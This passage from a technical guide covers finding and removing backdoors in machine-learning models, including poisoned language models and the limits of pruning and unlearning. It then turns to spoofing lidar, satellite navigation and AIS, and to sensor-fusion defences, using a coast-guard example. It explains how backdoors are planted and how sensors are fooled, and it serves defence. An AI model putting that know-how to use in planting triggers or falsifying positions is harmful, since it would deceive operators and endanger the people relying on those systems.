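ρ(c) = σ(c) / σ(∅)

where σ measures the link between input and parameters, with the string added in the numerator and without it in the denominator. Planted triggers tended to have low ratios and jailbreaks higher ones. Keeping only strings with a ratio of at most 0.80 and a success rate of at least 30% removed most of the false alarms and almost none of the triggers. However, the study's description of the method sets the cut-off at 0.70, so the right value still needs testing on new models.

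Ship tracks have no vocabulary to search, but the coast guard could list 2,000 short manoeuvres and add each one to 200 suspicious test tracks. The tool would then score 400,000 tracks, as many as it normally scores in 40 days. A manoeuvre that made nearly all 200 tracks look ordinary to the tool would be worth investigating as a possible trigger. The test would find the smuggling ring's trigger only if the list contained something close to it.

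### Why a clean result does not prove a clean model

A failed search may only mean that the defender looked in the wrong place. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that an attacker who trains a model and hands it to a client can plant a backdoor that no practical search could find.

Goldwasser and colleagues' first construction works on any classifier and uses digital signatures. The attacker in effect builds a signature check into the model and keeps the private key. With the key, the attacker can alter an input slightly so that it passes the check and receives whatever label the attacker wants. A client who can only run the model cannot feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. Goldwasser and colleagues also showed that backdoors of this kind can survive further training.

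In the second construction, the attacker uses honest data and the agreed training procedure, and tampers only with the procedure's random numbers. A client who has the weights and the training data then has no efficient way to distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one.

These proofs assume that the inspector has limited computing power, that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, and that the attacker controls the training rather than just supplying data. The second construction covers only two simple kinds of model, one based on random features and the other a network with a single hidden layer. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably leave detectable traces, citing the spectral signatures described earlier.

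Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves part of that expectation. If an attacker plants a trigger rule only through the labels of poisoned examples, the training software has to learn the rule from those examples. A defender with the weights and as many correctly labelled examples, with and without the trigger, can learn the rule in the same way, so the attacker cannot plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

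Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the trigger depended on one secret position in a list of 16 numbers, the attacker's models recognised it with 86% to 94% accuracy and the defender's with 85% to 93%. When the trigger depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, accuracy stayed near 50% for both, which is no better than guessing.

But defenders rarely have examples of the trigger, and the proof gives no method for getting them. It also doesn't cover attackers who write to the weights directly or design the poisoned inputs around a secret key. The coast guard's options therefore depend on who trained the model. If the coast guard trained the tool itself and a bribed supplier only mislabelled tracks, it could in principle reconstruct the trigger. If a contractor trained the tool, inspection alone cannot rule out a backdoor, and the coast guard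 has to rely on controlling or reproducing the training.

### Choosing a repair

Once developers have good evidence of poison, they can replace the model or try to correct it. As before, we assume that training the coastal-watch tool takes ten minutes and that the suspect data are supplier 4's 30,000 tracks.

| Repair | Cost | Evidence that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Return to an earlier model | Minutes, plus whatever the model learned from later data | Lineage records show that the earlier model never used the suspect tracks |
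| Retrain without the suspect data | Ten minutes of computing, full retesting and the loss of 30,000 tracks | Lineage records show that the new training set excludes them |
| Retrain only the affected parts | Less computing, but developers must split the training in advance and may lose accuracy | Lineage records show which parts used the suspect tracks |
| Prune and fine-tune | A short training run and a few hundred clean examples | Tests with the trigger |
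| Machine unlearning | Often a tenth or less of the original training | Comparison with a retrained model |

The first three repairs are easier to verify because the new model has never been trained on the identified poison, but they still depend on finding all of it. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports experiments in which retraining failed to remove the harm from manipulating 1% of the training data, even when developers had identified and deleted 80% of the manipulated examples. Schoepf and Foster (2024) explain in *Potion* that the undiscovered poison plants the trigger again in the new model.

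The coast guard should therefore delete everything from supplier 4 instead of only the tracks that look false. If the intruder planted 250 false tracks and the developers recognised 200, deleting only those 200 would leave 50 in the new training set. Deleting all 30,000 of the supplier's tracks removes all the poison, though it also discards good tracks.

Retraining only the affected parts requires planning. Sharded training, which Bourtoule and colleagues proposed in 2021, uses voting sub-models like those in partitioned training, so developers who find a bad record can retrain only the sub-model that used it. Suppose that the coast guard has 20 sub-models with 10,000 tracks each. If 250 poisoned tracks are spread at random, the chance that any given sub-model has none is

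0.95²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.0003%

All 20 sub-models will almost certainly need retraining, so sharding saves no retraining. If the developers instead divide the tracks by supplier, supplier 4's data affect only three sub-models, and the coast guard can switch those off immediately. But each sub-model then learns only the ships and habits that one supplier records.

Pruning removes parts of a network that seem to serve the backdoor, and fine-tuning on clean data then repairs some of the damage. Pruning appeals to defenders who lack the training data, but its results are uneven. Hughes and colleagues removed half of the attention heads or half of the MLP layers from their models, without fine-tuning them afterwards. The success rate of the backdoor for harmful requests fell from about 21% to between 7% and 10%, but the models also lost about a quarter of their score on a general knowledge test. With 90% pruning,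 the success rate of the backdoor for negative writing rose from 46% to between 61% and 81%, while the knowledge score fell to chance.

Fine-tuning alone is no more dependable. In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, Kim and Lee (2026) poisoned 20% of a model's training examples so that it gave abusive answers, then fine-tuned it on 128 clean ones. The attack's success rate fell from 83.5% to 1.8% when the trigger was a particular writing style, but only to 80.3% when it was a rare word. Replacing half of the model's parameters with those of a clean model before fine-tuning reduced the rate to 10.1% for the rare word, but the rate was still 80.3% for a trigger based on sentence structure.

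Kim and Lee's own method brought all of these rates below 1%. Developers add their own harmless triggers to the training data, so that the model comes to treat these and the attacker's triggers alike, and then train the model to ignore them. This could help a team that suspects poison but cannot find it. But the method requires control of the original training, and on one model it reduced accuracy on ordinary instructions by several percentage points.

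TrojAI combines the two aims of a repair into one score:

fidelity = ((A₀ − A₁) / A₀) × (C₁ / C₀)

A is the attack's success rate and C is accuracy on clean inputs, with 0 meaning before the repair and 1 after it. If a repair cuts the attack's success from 100% to 10% and accuracy from 95% to 93%, the score is 0.9 × 0.98, or about 0.88. Despite this high score, the attack would still succeed one time in ten. Calculating the score also requires the trigger, since nobody can measure A without it. In one TrojAI test on image classifiers, simple pruning scored 0.52, while a method that corrected the network's internal activations scored 0.97. Reese and colleagues still describe complete removal as an unsolved problem.

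### Why unlearning often leaves poison behind

Machine unlearning is meant to change a finished model into the one that developers would have obtained without certain training examples. Researchers developed it largely for privacy laws that let people ask a company to delete their data. It might also remove the effects of poisoned examples without a new training run that takes weeks. The coast guard can retrain its model in ten minutes, so it has little reason to use unlearning, but the method may matter if the tool is built on a large downloaded model.

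*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight unlearning methods under generous conditions. Each method was given every poisoned example and up to 10% of the computing used in the original training. The models were an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and a 355-million-parameter GPT-2 trained to judge film reviews. The researchers poisoned 1.5% to 2.5% of the data, using attacks that lowered general accuracy, caused errors the attacker chose, planted a backdoor or only left a hidden statistical trace.

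No method removed the effects of all these attacks. Further training on clean data alone, the simplest method, worked quite well against general degradation. It raised the image classifier's accuracy from 81.67% after poisoning to 87.71%, compared with 89.24% after retraining. It usually failed against the targeted attack. Some other methods reduced the model's accuracy to chance. Gradient ascent, which reverses the training steps for the poisoned examples, helped against targeted errors in the image classifier but not in GPT-2.

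Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations, which they tested on simpler models. The first is that poison moves a model further than the same number of ordinary examples does, so undoing it takes more steps than the budget allows. The second is that poison moves the model in directions that clean examples hardly affect, so further training on clean data does not reverse the change. The second explanation fits the formula from Halder and colleagues, in which poison shifts a model most in the directions that clean data constrain least.

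The study also found a fault in a common test of unlearning, which uses a model's errors to infer whether it was trained on a given example. Most of the eight methods appeared to work by that test. The researchers then added known random noise to some training examples and measured whether the model still responded to that noise after unlearning. It did, so the earlier test had missed the remaining influence.

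Later studies have improved particular methods without overturning the main result. *MUBox* (2025) tested several methods with the poisoned data already identified and found that their success varied greatly with the type and setting of the attack. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) proposes fine-tuning a copy of the model on triggered examples to isolate the parameter change that the trigger causes, then removing that change. This approach is most direct when developers know the trigger.

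Gradient ascent may also redirect a trigger instead of removing it. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi, 2026) addresses this flaw. In the coastal-watch tool, pushing triggered tracks away from "ordinary" pushes them towards "suspicious". Suppose the repaired model flags all 200 refrigerated ships in the test set, 10 suspicious and 190 ordinary, when testers add the trigger turns to their tracks. Testers who added the turns only to the suspicious ships would think the repair had worked perfectly. Anyone who knew the turns could then fill the officer's list with harmless ships.

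Their alternative trains the model to give the same output with and without the suspected trigger. To test this, they add the trigger to every test example, keep the true labels and compare the repaired model's accuracy with that of a clean retrained model. The new method beat the strongest alternative in 30 of 45 combinations of model, dataset and attack. In the worst case, its accuracy on the triggered examples was 46.8%, compared with 78.5% for the retrained model. The method must estimate the trigger from examples that a filter has flagged, so it repairs the model poorly when the filter is inaccurate.

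Unlearning has an advantage when developers have found only part of the poison. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, a method called Selective Synaptic Dampening removed a simple backdoor when the defenders had identified just 10% of the manipulated data. The method weakens parameters that matter much more to the identified poison than to the remaining data, and other examples with the same trigger are likely to depend on those parameters too. Schoepf and Foster's version of the method reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. But the original method was one of the eight that Pawelczyk and colleagues tested, so it should not be trusted against poison without a common trigger.

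Attackers can also target the repair. *Hard to Forget* (2021) showed that attackers can design poison to slow down some unlearning methods with a mathematical guarantee, which removes those methods' advantage over retraining. Developers should retrain if they can afford to and can identify the whole suspect source.

### What to do when poison comes to light

In the earlier example of supplier 4, the intrusion was discovered after version 2 of the tool had been in service for 90 days. Nobody knows what the intruder wanted.

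The coast guard should first copy the evidence, because a rushed repair can overwrite it. The copies should include version 2, its training and test data, the code and settings, the lineage log, the daily rankings and the record of who had access. Staff then hash the copies and store them where the developers cannot change them. This should take minutes, but if it takes longer, the coast guard should not delay withdrawing version 2.

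Next, the coast guard withdraws version 2 and the two models linked to it in the lineage records. Version 1, which used no data from supplier 4, can return to service after a short test. If there were no safe earlier version, officers would use the fallback procedure.

The developers then retrain without supplier 4's tracks and, before anyone relies on the new model, use it to rescore the past 90 days. Suppose 240 ships that version 2 had ranked lower now appear in a day's top 20. Some of these changes will come from randomness in training. To estimate how many, the developers can train a second clean model from a different random start and compare the two. If the clean models disagree about 150 ships, the poison probably accounts for about 90 of the 240.

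Officers cannot tell which 90 from the total alone, so they should review all 240, starting with the largest falls. A move from 18th place to 25th is probably noise, but a move from 12th to 6,000th needs an explanation. At ten minutes per ship, the review takes 40 hours. The coast guard can inspect these ships on their next visit and warn the ports they have called at since. It should also look at ships that version 2 ranked too high. If a crew faces a penalty or extra checks partly because of that ranking, someone needs to reconsider the case.

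This review may reveal the trigger. Suppose that 15 ships fell below 5,000th place and that 11 of them made the same sequence of turns. Defenders usually lack examples like those 11 tracks. To test whether the turns are the trigger, the developers can add them to other suspicious tracks and score those tracks with the preserved copy of version 2 on an isolated machine.

The retrained model must then pass the same test, in which the developers add the turns to 300 suspicious tracks. If the model still rates all 300 as suspicious, they can be 95% confident that the trigger works on fewer than 1% of such tracks, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5%. They also add the turns to ordinary tracks, in case the trigger now makes the model rate those as suspicious, and repeat the usual accuracy tests for each vessel type.

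Before restoring the tool, the coast guard can run the new model beside version 1 for two weeks and have officers examine the cases where the two disagree most. Someone outside the development team should approve the tool's return and record the reasons. Even if the investigators never find a trigger, the new model can go into service, because the lineage records show that it was trained without supplier 4's tracks.

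## How manipulated sensor readings lead to unsafe decisions

Even an unpoisoned coastal-watch model will rank a smuggler as harmless if the positions it receives describe a harmless voyage. Most sensors measure one physical quantity and infer another from it; a radar, for example, infers distance from the delay of an echo. An attacker can falsify the measured quantity or make the inference fail. The immediate result is a false object, a missing object or a wrong position. This error leads to an unsafe decision only if it passes through every step between the sensor and the decision.

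### What each sensor relies on

| Sensor | What it measures | How an attacker can falsify it | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite navigation | Arrival times of radio signals from satellites | Imitate the signals with different timing | Wrong position |
| Lidar (laser scanner) | Round-trip time of its own light | Send false pulses, or redirect the light | False or missing object, or wrong position |
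| Radar | Delay, frequency and direction of radio echoes | Imitate the echo or drown it | False, missing or displaced object |
| Camera | Patterns of light | Add a printed or projected pattern, or dazzle the lens | False, missing or misidentified object |
| Inertial sensor | Acceleration and rotation | Disturb the chip with sound or electromagnetic waves | False motion, and so a wrong position |

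Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond, so a small timing error can make a satellite-navigation receiver compute a badly wrong position. In a "carry-off" attack, the false signal gradually overpowers the real one, and the computed position drifts away without a jump. Zhang and colleagues note that attackers can often control the false position only to within metres. That imprecision is a handicap when attacking a self-driving car, which typically has less than a metre between itself and the lane markings, according to *SLAMSpoof* (2025), but it would hardly matter to a smuggler who wants to appear 12 kilometres away.

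A lidar times a pulse of its own light to an object and back, and computes the distance as

d = c · Δt / 2

where c is the speed of light and Δt is the round-trip time. An echo from 60 metres away takes 400 nanoseconds. If a false pulse reaches the lidar after 200 nanoseconds, it can register as a point at 30 metres, and enough such points form a false object. A flood of false pulses buries the real echo instead, and the object disappears.

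The formula also assumes that the light travelled in a straight line. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) broke that assumption with ordinary mirrors. Suppose a mirror stands 10 metres from the lidar, and the reflected light hits an object 5 metres from the mirror and returns the same way. The lidar then reports an object 15 metres away, behind the mirror, where there may be nothing. At another angle, the mirror reflects the light away from the lidar, which hides whatever is behind the mirror. On a real vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving program, the false points led to emergency braking.

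Many vehicles also locate themselves by matching lidar scans to a map or to earlier scans. In *DisorientLiDAR*, Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed that hiding a few distinctive roadside features makes this matching less accurate. In their tests with Autoware, the vehicle's estimated position drifted noticeably, even though nobody had touched the lidar or sent it a signal.

Radar times radio waves in the same way and also calculates speed from the shift in their frequency. Attackers can imitate an echo to create a false object or change a real one's apparent position, or saturate the receiver to hide an object. Their signals weaken with distance, which limits attacks on the short-range radars in cars. Those limits do not apply to a coastal radar, which works over much longer distances.

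Software infers objects from the light a camera records, so a printed patch can add an object, hide one or change what the software calls it. A patch designed for one viewpoint tends to fail as the vehicle moves. Inertial sensors contain tiny structures that shift when the vehicle accelerates or turns, and sound at a pitch that makes these structures resonate can produce false motion readings. The attacker usually has to be close, and background noise, shielding or the way the sensor is mounted can spoil the attack.

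### Following an error from sensor to action

A self-driving car processes its sensor readings in stages. Perception identifies objects, and localisation estimates the car's own position. Tracking links the objects from one frame (a single scan or image) to the next, prediction extrapolates their movement, and planning chooses the car's actions. Zhang and colleagues' error-propagation graph shows how a false reading passes through these stages. Its nodes are attacks, errors and physical consequences. Each arrow between nodes has a condition, such as that the software must give lidar data more weight than camera data when combining them.

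Whether an error meets these conditions depends largely on three attributes:

- Precision is how closely the attacker controls the error. It ranges from an uncontrolled disturbance to a reliable, exact one.
- Continuity is how steadily the error lasts. It is low if the attack affects a single frame and high if it affects every frame. An attack that works in fewer than 90% of frames rates medium at best.
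- Distance is how far from the vehicle the error appears. A close error demands an immediate response, one at medium range will matter soon, and a far one has no direct effect.

A car's tracking software keeps an object through brief gaps because sensors sometimes miss real objects, but this tolerance can also make an attack more reliable. Suppose an attacker can make a false object appear in each frame with a probability of 90%, independently of the other frames. The chance that it appears in all ten of ten consecutive frames is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If the tracker drops an object only after two missed frames in a row, the chance that it keeps the false object through all ten frames is about 92%.

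The graph is qualitative, so a complete path shows that an attack could cause harm, but not how often it would. Two experts drew each attack's graph separately and then reconciled their versions, and 15 researchers reviewed graphs of attacks they knew well. At least 90% rated the graphs correct or largely correct on each of six points, but only 53% approved of the treatment of uncertainty.

### A false car at close and medium range

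The false car example from Zhang and colleagues shows how these attributes work together. An attacker has to match the dense set of points that a real car immediately ahead would return, so a false object within 5 metres is still difficult to produce against modern lidars and robust detection software.

An attacker can instead create a false car that starts further away and moves. Suppose it appears 40 metres ahead and seems to slow down, so that the gap shrinks by 12 metres a second. After one second, or ten frames for a typical lidar, the gap is 28 metres. The prediction software extrapolates this motion and predicts a collision in 28/12, or about 2.3, seconds, so the planner brakes hard. The attacker doesn't have to fake a close object, because the software predicts that the medium-range one will soon be close.

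The attacker has to keep the false car moving consistently from frame to frame. Zhang and colleagues consider this achievable with existing techniques, which seems optimistic for the newest lidars, whose firing times are hard to predict. The vehicle's software may also hinder the attack. Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, smooths an object's path before predicting its movement and may make no prediction for a slow object. The vehicle could also reject the lidar reading if its camera shows an empty road.

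### Why fooling one component is not enough

Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation in Zhang and colleagues' review, researchers had tested only four against sensor fusion. The other 55 might still work, since fusion has weaknesses of its own, but their reported success rates are for a car with one working sensor.

Even without fusion, an attack that often fools a detector may not change how the car drives. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues in which attacks made a detector fail more than 70% of the time but could still leave the complete driving system's behaviour unchanged. Tracking could explain this. At ten frames a second, a detector that misses a parked car in 70% of frames still finds it three times a second on average, which may be enough for the tracker to keep tracking the car.

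Some errors are also dangerous only in certain situations. Hiding a car directly ahead is dangerous almost anywhere, but a misread traffic sign causes a collision only if another vehicle is in the way. Zhang and colleagues found that these indirect attacks caused harm only in carefully designed scenes.

Component tests can also understate the danger. In a demonstration on recorded driving data, Zhang and colleagues changed the label of a nearby vehicle from "car" to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker discarded the car's history, and the software stopped predicting where the car would go. In a second demonstration, they shifted the software's estimate of its own vehicle's position by less than a metre, and the software wrongly predicted that another vehicle would accelerate towards it. A tester who considered only the size of the initial error would have called both attacks minor.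 No vehicle was driving on these predictions, so the demonstrations did not show physical harm.

Tracking also protects a system only if it has a separate tracker. End-to-end driving systems, which the error-propagation graph leaves out, use a single network to turn camera images directly into driving commands. *AD²* (2026) tested such systems in a driving simulator and found that disturbing only some frames made them drive significantly worse.

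### Lidar attacks on moving vehicles

Until recently, researchers had tested lidar spoofing only indoors or on vehicles moving at walking pace. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) still describes it as hard to sustain against a moving target, because the attacker needs precise aim, tight timing and continuous contact with the sensor.

*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) showed that lidar spoofing against a moving car is possible on a straight, flat road. A person drove a car with a lidar on its roof along a private road at up to 60 km/h, towards a pedestrian standing beside the lane. When the car was about 110 metres away, the researchers began the attack from the roadside and tried to hide the pedestrian. They tested two recent lidars, one with pulse fingerprinting, which helps a lidar recognise its own light, and one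 without. The table shows how often the detection software missed the pedestrian at 60 km/h, alongside the normal miss rate.

| Distance to pedestrian | No fingerprinting: normal | No fingerprinting: under attack | Fingerprinting: normal | Fingerprinting: under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
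| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |

With the lidar that lacked fingerprinting, the attack hid the pedestrian almost continuously until the car was about 20 metres away. A car at 60 km/h needs that distance to brake, not counting reaction time, and covers the 50 metres before it in three seconds.

For the lidar with fingerprinting, the study gives a figure of 50% at 20 to 30 metres, but the software missed the pedestrian about half the time even without an attack. The experiment therefore shows no clear effect from the attack at that range, though it does show one further away. The two lidars also used different detection software, so the table cannot isolate the benefit of fingerprinting.

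A person was driving in these high-speed runs, so they tested only detection. In separate tests, Sato and colleagues let Autoware drive a small vehicle. At 5 km/h, it hit an inflatable car that the attack had hidden; in a normal run, it had stopped 7 metres short of the car. At 15 km/h, it stopped for a false wall and stayed there as long as the attack continued. The vehicle had an older lidar with a predictable scanning pattern, and its object detection used lidar alone. Sato and colleagues think a crash at high speed is very likely, which is reasonable for a car that relies on lidar, but they have not demonstrated one. The tests also don't show how a car with working cameras and radar would respond.

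In a second study, *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) simulated attacks that make a vehicle misjudge its position rather than miss an object. They tested three programs that locate a vehicle from its lidar scans, at 100 places on each of three routes, and counted an attack as successful if it caused an error of at least 3 metres. Their method succeeded in 87.2% of trials on average, compared with 22.8% for an earlier one. The earlier method worked poorly where there were many buildings or other features to match, so the new method removes what had looked like a natural defence.

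In indoor experiments with a real lidar, the attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time. That rate comes from processing each recording 100 times with different random settings, not from 100 separate attacks. The lidar was again an older model, and Nagata and colleagues expect newer ones to resist better. In simulation, comparing the lidar's estimate with inertial sensor data caught 97% of the spoofing errors, and 96% of the alarms were correct.

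### What newer lidars changed

Newer lidars make false objects much harder to create. To place a false point at a chosen distance, an attacker has to know when the lidar will fire. Many recent models randomise the timing, and some fire several lasers at once, so a false pulse appears at an unpredictable distance or fails to match the expected echoes. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) tested nine popular lidars in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*. Their project page, *new gen lidar sec*, reports that key assumptions behind earlier attacks failed for all but the oldest, the VLP-16. Weak randomisation still allows some false points. *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (2024) cites success rates above 35% against industry-grade detectors despite such randomisation.

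Random timing does little against an attacker who only wants to hide an object, because the attacker can flood the lidar with pulses without synchronising them to its own. Pulse fingerprinting helps more. The lidar sends pulses in pairs, varies the interval between them, and accepts only echoes with the right interval. But if enough false pulses arrive, some pairs will match by chance. Manufacturers added both features to stop lidars from interfering with one another, and they can make the fingerprint only so complex, because extra pulses mean more laser power, which could harm people's eyes.

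Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, therefore designed a chip that also checks brightness. For each measurement, the lidar chooses an interval Δt and a brightness ratio r between the two pulses. It accepts a returning pair only if

|Δt′ − Δt| ≤ τ and |r′ − r| ≤ ε

where Δt′ and r′ are the measured values, and τ and ε are the permitted errors. The ratio survives the journey because both pulses follow the same path. If the lidar sends pulses with strengths of 5 and 3, and 1% of the light returns, the echoes have strengths of 0.05 and 0.03, which is still 5 to 3. A false pair has to match both values at once.

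In an indoor test with a pedestrian 40 metres away, 73% of measurements were correct under attack with the check, and none without it. Nonaka and colleagues scanned the scene twice at different laser strengths and applied the brightness test to the recorded data afterwards, rather than live on the chip. They tried only one kind of attack. A lidar that loses 27% of its points may still miss a small object. A different defence would be needed against an attacker who relays the lidar's own pulses, and presumably against one who uses a mirror, since the reflected light is genuine.

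### When a person reads the false picture

In decision support, the final stage is a person instead of a planner. Suppose a smuggler's ship stops outside the bay for three hours one night, while its crew falsifies its AIS messages to show it at an ordinary anchorage 12 kilometres away.

This attack needs little precision, because a ship 100 metres from its usual place in an anchorage looks normal, but the false track must stay continuous for far longer than in an attack on a car. If the reported position jumped 12 kilometres in a minute, the implied speed of 720 km/h would fail the simplest check. At a believable 20 km/h, the reported position takes 36 minutes to reach the anchorage and another 36 to rejoin the ship after the three-hour stop, for a total of 252 minutes. The vehicle studies barely cover attacks this long, and Khan and colleagues list a bias towards short evaluations among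 the field's main gaps.

The size of the position error matters less here than where the ship ranks relative to the cut-off on the officer's list. A fall from 12th place to about 6,000th hides the ship, while a fall from 9,000th to 9,500th would change nothing because the ship was already below the cut-off. The ranking model amplifies the error, much as prediction does in the car. It turns an error of 12 kilometres into a fall of thousands of places because it treats a stop outside the bay differently from a stop at an anchorage.

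A car's planner must respond within a fraction of a second, but the officer can take ten minutes, telephone the port or turn a camera towards the ship. However, an officer who opened the false track would still see an ordinary vessel at anchor, unless the tool also displayed the unexplained radar echo outside the bay.

False objects are easier to discover, but they still waste time. Suppose someone broadcasts signals for ten fictitious ships that behave like smugglers, and all ten enter the day's top 20 for inspection, displacing ten real ships. A patrol boat sent 40 kilometres at 40 km/h loses two hours on the round trip, but its crew finds no ship and reports this. After several such trips, the officer may dismiss real alerts, much as pilots of spoofed airliners have had to decide which cockpit warnings to believe.

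A test of the coastal-watch tool should therefore continue as far as the patrol decision. Suppose that testers falsify a ship's position 100 times, with these results:

| Stage | Attacks stopped here | Attacks remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The tool receives the false position | 5 | 95 |
| Automatic checks examine the track | 35 | 60 |
| The model ranks the ship | 15 | 45 |
| The officer decides where to send the patrol | 9 | 36 |

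A test of the receiver alone would measure a 95% success rate for the attack, but the attack changes the decision 36% of the time. In the table, the automatic checks stopped 35 attacks and the officer stopped nine, so a coast guard that relied on the officer to catch false positions would be using one of its weaker safeguards.

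## Cross-checking sensors through fusion

A coast guard can stop a false position at the satellite receiver or catch it later by comparing it with data from other sensors. Checks at the receiver need no second sensor, but they work against only some kinds of attack.

### Authenticating the satellite signal

Civilian satellite-navigation signals have a public format, so anyone with the right transmitter can imitate them. Galileo, the European Union's system, now offers a free check against forgery called Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA). It protects the navigation message, in which each satellite broadcasts its orbit and the time. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation*, describe the procedure, which usually runs as follows:

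1. The satellite broadcasts its navigation message.
2. In the next 30-second block of data, it broadcasts a tag, a short code computed from the message and a secret key.
3. One block later, it publishes the key.
4. The receiver computes the tag for itself and accepts the message if the two tags match.

A forger would need the key before its publication. The keys form a chain in which each one is the hash of the next:

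Kᵢ = H(Kᵢ₊₁)

Galileo generates the chain of keys starting with the last key and publishes them in the opposite order. Anyone who receives K₆ can confirm it by checking that it hashes to K₅, but cannot work out K₇. Galileo also signs the first key, so the receiver knows that the whole chain is genuine.

The scheme works only if the receiver knows the time, because a forger can use keys that Galileo has already published. The receiver therefore compares its own clock with the time in the signal and rejects the signal if they differ by more than a set limit, typically 30 seconds. When Wang and colleagues altered the clock as well as the signal, all four receivers they tested, two of them commercial products, accepted false positions as authentic. Operators should therefore take the receiver's time from a source that outsiders cannot change, and restrict who can set the clock.

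OSNMA became operational on 24 July 2025. According to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026), all trucks and buses newly registered in the EU since December 2025 must have a tachograph that supports it. Romania is among the first countries to require Galileo-authenticated positioning on new patrol vessels.

Jamming can make authentication fail even when nobody is spoofing. RNTF's *Galileo ONSMA impacted by jamming* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a Finnish Geospatial Research Institute study that recorded real interference in eastern Estonia. The receiver kept tracking the satellites, but authentication failed for some of them and was available less often overall. A patrol boat's software should therefore mark an unauthenticated position as unverified rather than discard it as false, because otherwise a jammer could leave the crew with no position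 at all.

An authentic message does not guarantee a correct position either. OSNMA does not protect the arrival times that the receiver uses to measure distances. An attacker who delays one satellite's genuine signal by 10 microseconds adds 3 kilometres to the measured distance, and the delay is far too short for the 30-second clock check to detect.

Galileo's planned Signal Authentication Service addresses this by encrypting the ranging signal itself. ESA's *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions* reports that on 16 September 2026, five satellites broadcast the encrypted signal for two hours, and receivers in Norway and the Netherlands used it to compute their positions. Validation of the service is due in 2027.

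Better receivers can also check a signal's physical properties, such as its direction. Genuine signals arrive from satellites spread across the sky, whereas a single transmitter sends all its counterfeits from one direction. An array of antennas can detect the difference, but small devices rarely have one. Argo, Nardin and colleagues (2026), in *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices*, point out that many published defences need hardware or raw data that phones do not provide. They describe a 2017 navigation conference where someone accidentally left a signal simulator running, and many phones within about 10 metres picked up its signals and showed the wrong date or time. A patrol crew should not use a phone as an independent check on the boat's receiver.

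Authentication does not secure the positions that ships report to the coastal-watch tool. An AIS message contains no proof that the ship's receiver authenticated its position, so a crew can still report a false one. The coast guard can use authentication to protect its own boats and clocks, but it has to check other ships' positions by comparing sensors.

### Finding the distance on which most sensors agree

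Fusion usually gives more weight to more precise sensors, which is sensible for random errors but dangerous when someone falsifies the most precise one. Suppose that four sources report a ship's distance from a coastal station:

| Source | Reported distance |
|---|---|
| Coastal radar | 4.0–4.6 km |
| Camera | 4.3–4.9 km |
| Satellite radar | 3.9–4.5 km |
| AIS | 9.8–10.0 km |

Each range covers the sensor's normal error. The AIS range is a third as wide as the others, so a standard weighted average gives AIS nine times the weight of any other source. The average places the ship at 8.5 kilometres, where no sensor has detected one.

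Keith Marzullo published a safer method in *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (1990). The user chooses f, the maximum number of false sources to tolerate out of n. The method finds every distance that lies within at least n − f of the reported ranges and returns the smallest interval containing all those distances. If at most f sources are false, at least n − f ranges include the true distance, so the interval must include it too.

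At most one of the four sources is false, so at least three of their ranges must overlap. The ranges from the two radars and the camera overlap between 4.3 and 4.5 kilometres, so the ship is that far away. The AIS range does not overlap any of the others, so AIS is the false source.

An attacker could try a smaller error, so that the false range overlaps the others. If AIS reported 4.45 to 4.65 kilometres, the result would widen to 4.3–4.6 kilometres. But no false AIS report can extend the result beyond 4.0–4.6 kilometres, because any distance outside that range would lie within the range of at most one other source. The method therefore limits the effect of a false report even when it cannot identify which source is false.

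### When two sources share one receiver

This protection depends on counting the sources correctly. Suppose the coast guard has no satellite radar image of the ship, but the ship also sends position reports by satellite link. These reports give a distance of 9.7 to 10.1 kilometres, and their positions come from the same onboard satellite receiver as those in the AIS messages.

With radar, camera, AIS and the satellite reports, no distance lies within three of the four ranges, so the method returns no answer. This correctly shows that more than one source is false. The result is worse at night, when the camera is unavailable and only two of the remaining three sources have to agree. AIS and the satellite reports agree on 9.8–10.0 kilometres, so a single spoofed receiver is enough to override the radar.

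To fix this, the tool should count the two reports as one source. The radar and the ship's receiver then give conflicting positions, and the tool cannot determine which is right, so it should show the officer both instead of choosing one.

### How many false sensors a system can tolerate

Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2014) studied the general question in *Secure Estimation and Control for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Adversarial Attacks*. They asked when software can recover the true state of a system, such as a ship's position and speed, from a series of readings if an attacker can make some sensors report anything at all. They proved that this is impossible if the attacker controls half or more of the sensors. With p sensors, the largest number q that any method can tolerate therefore satisfies

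q < p / 2

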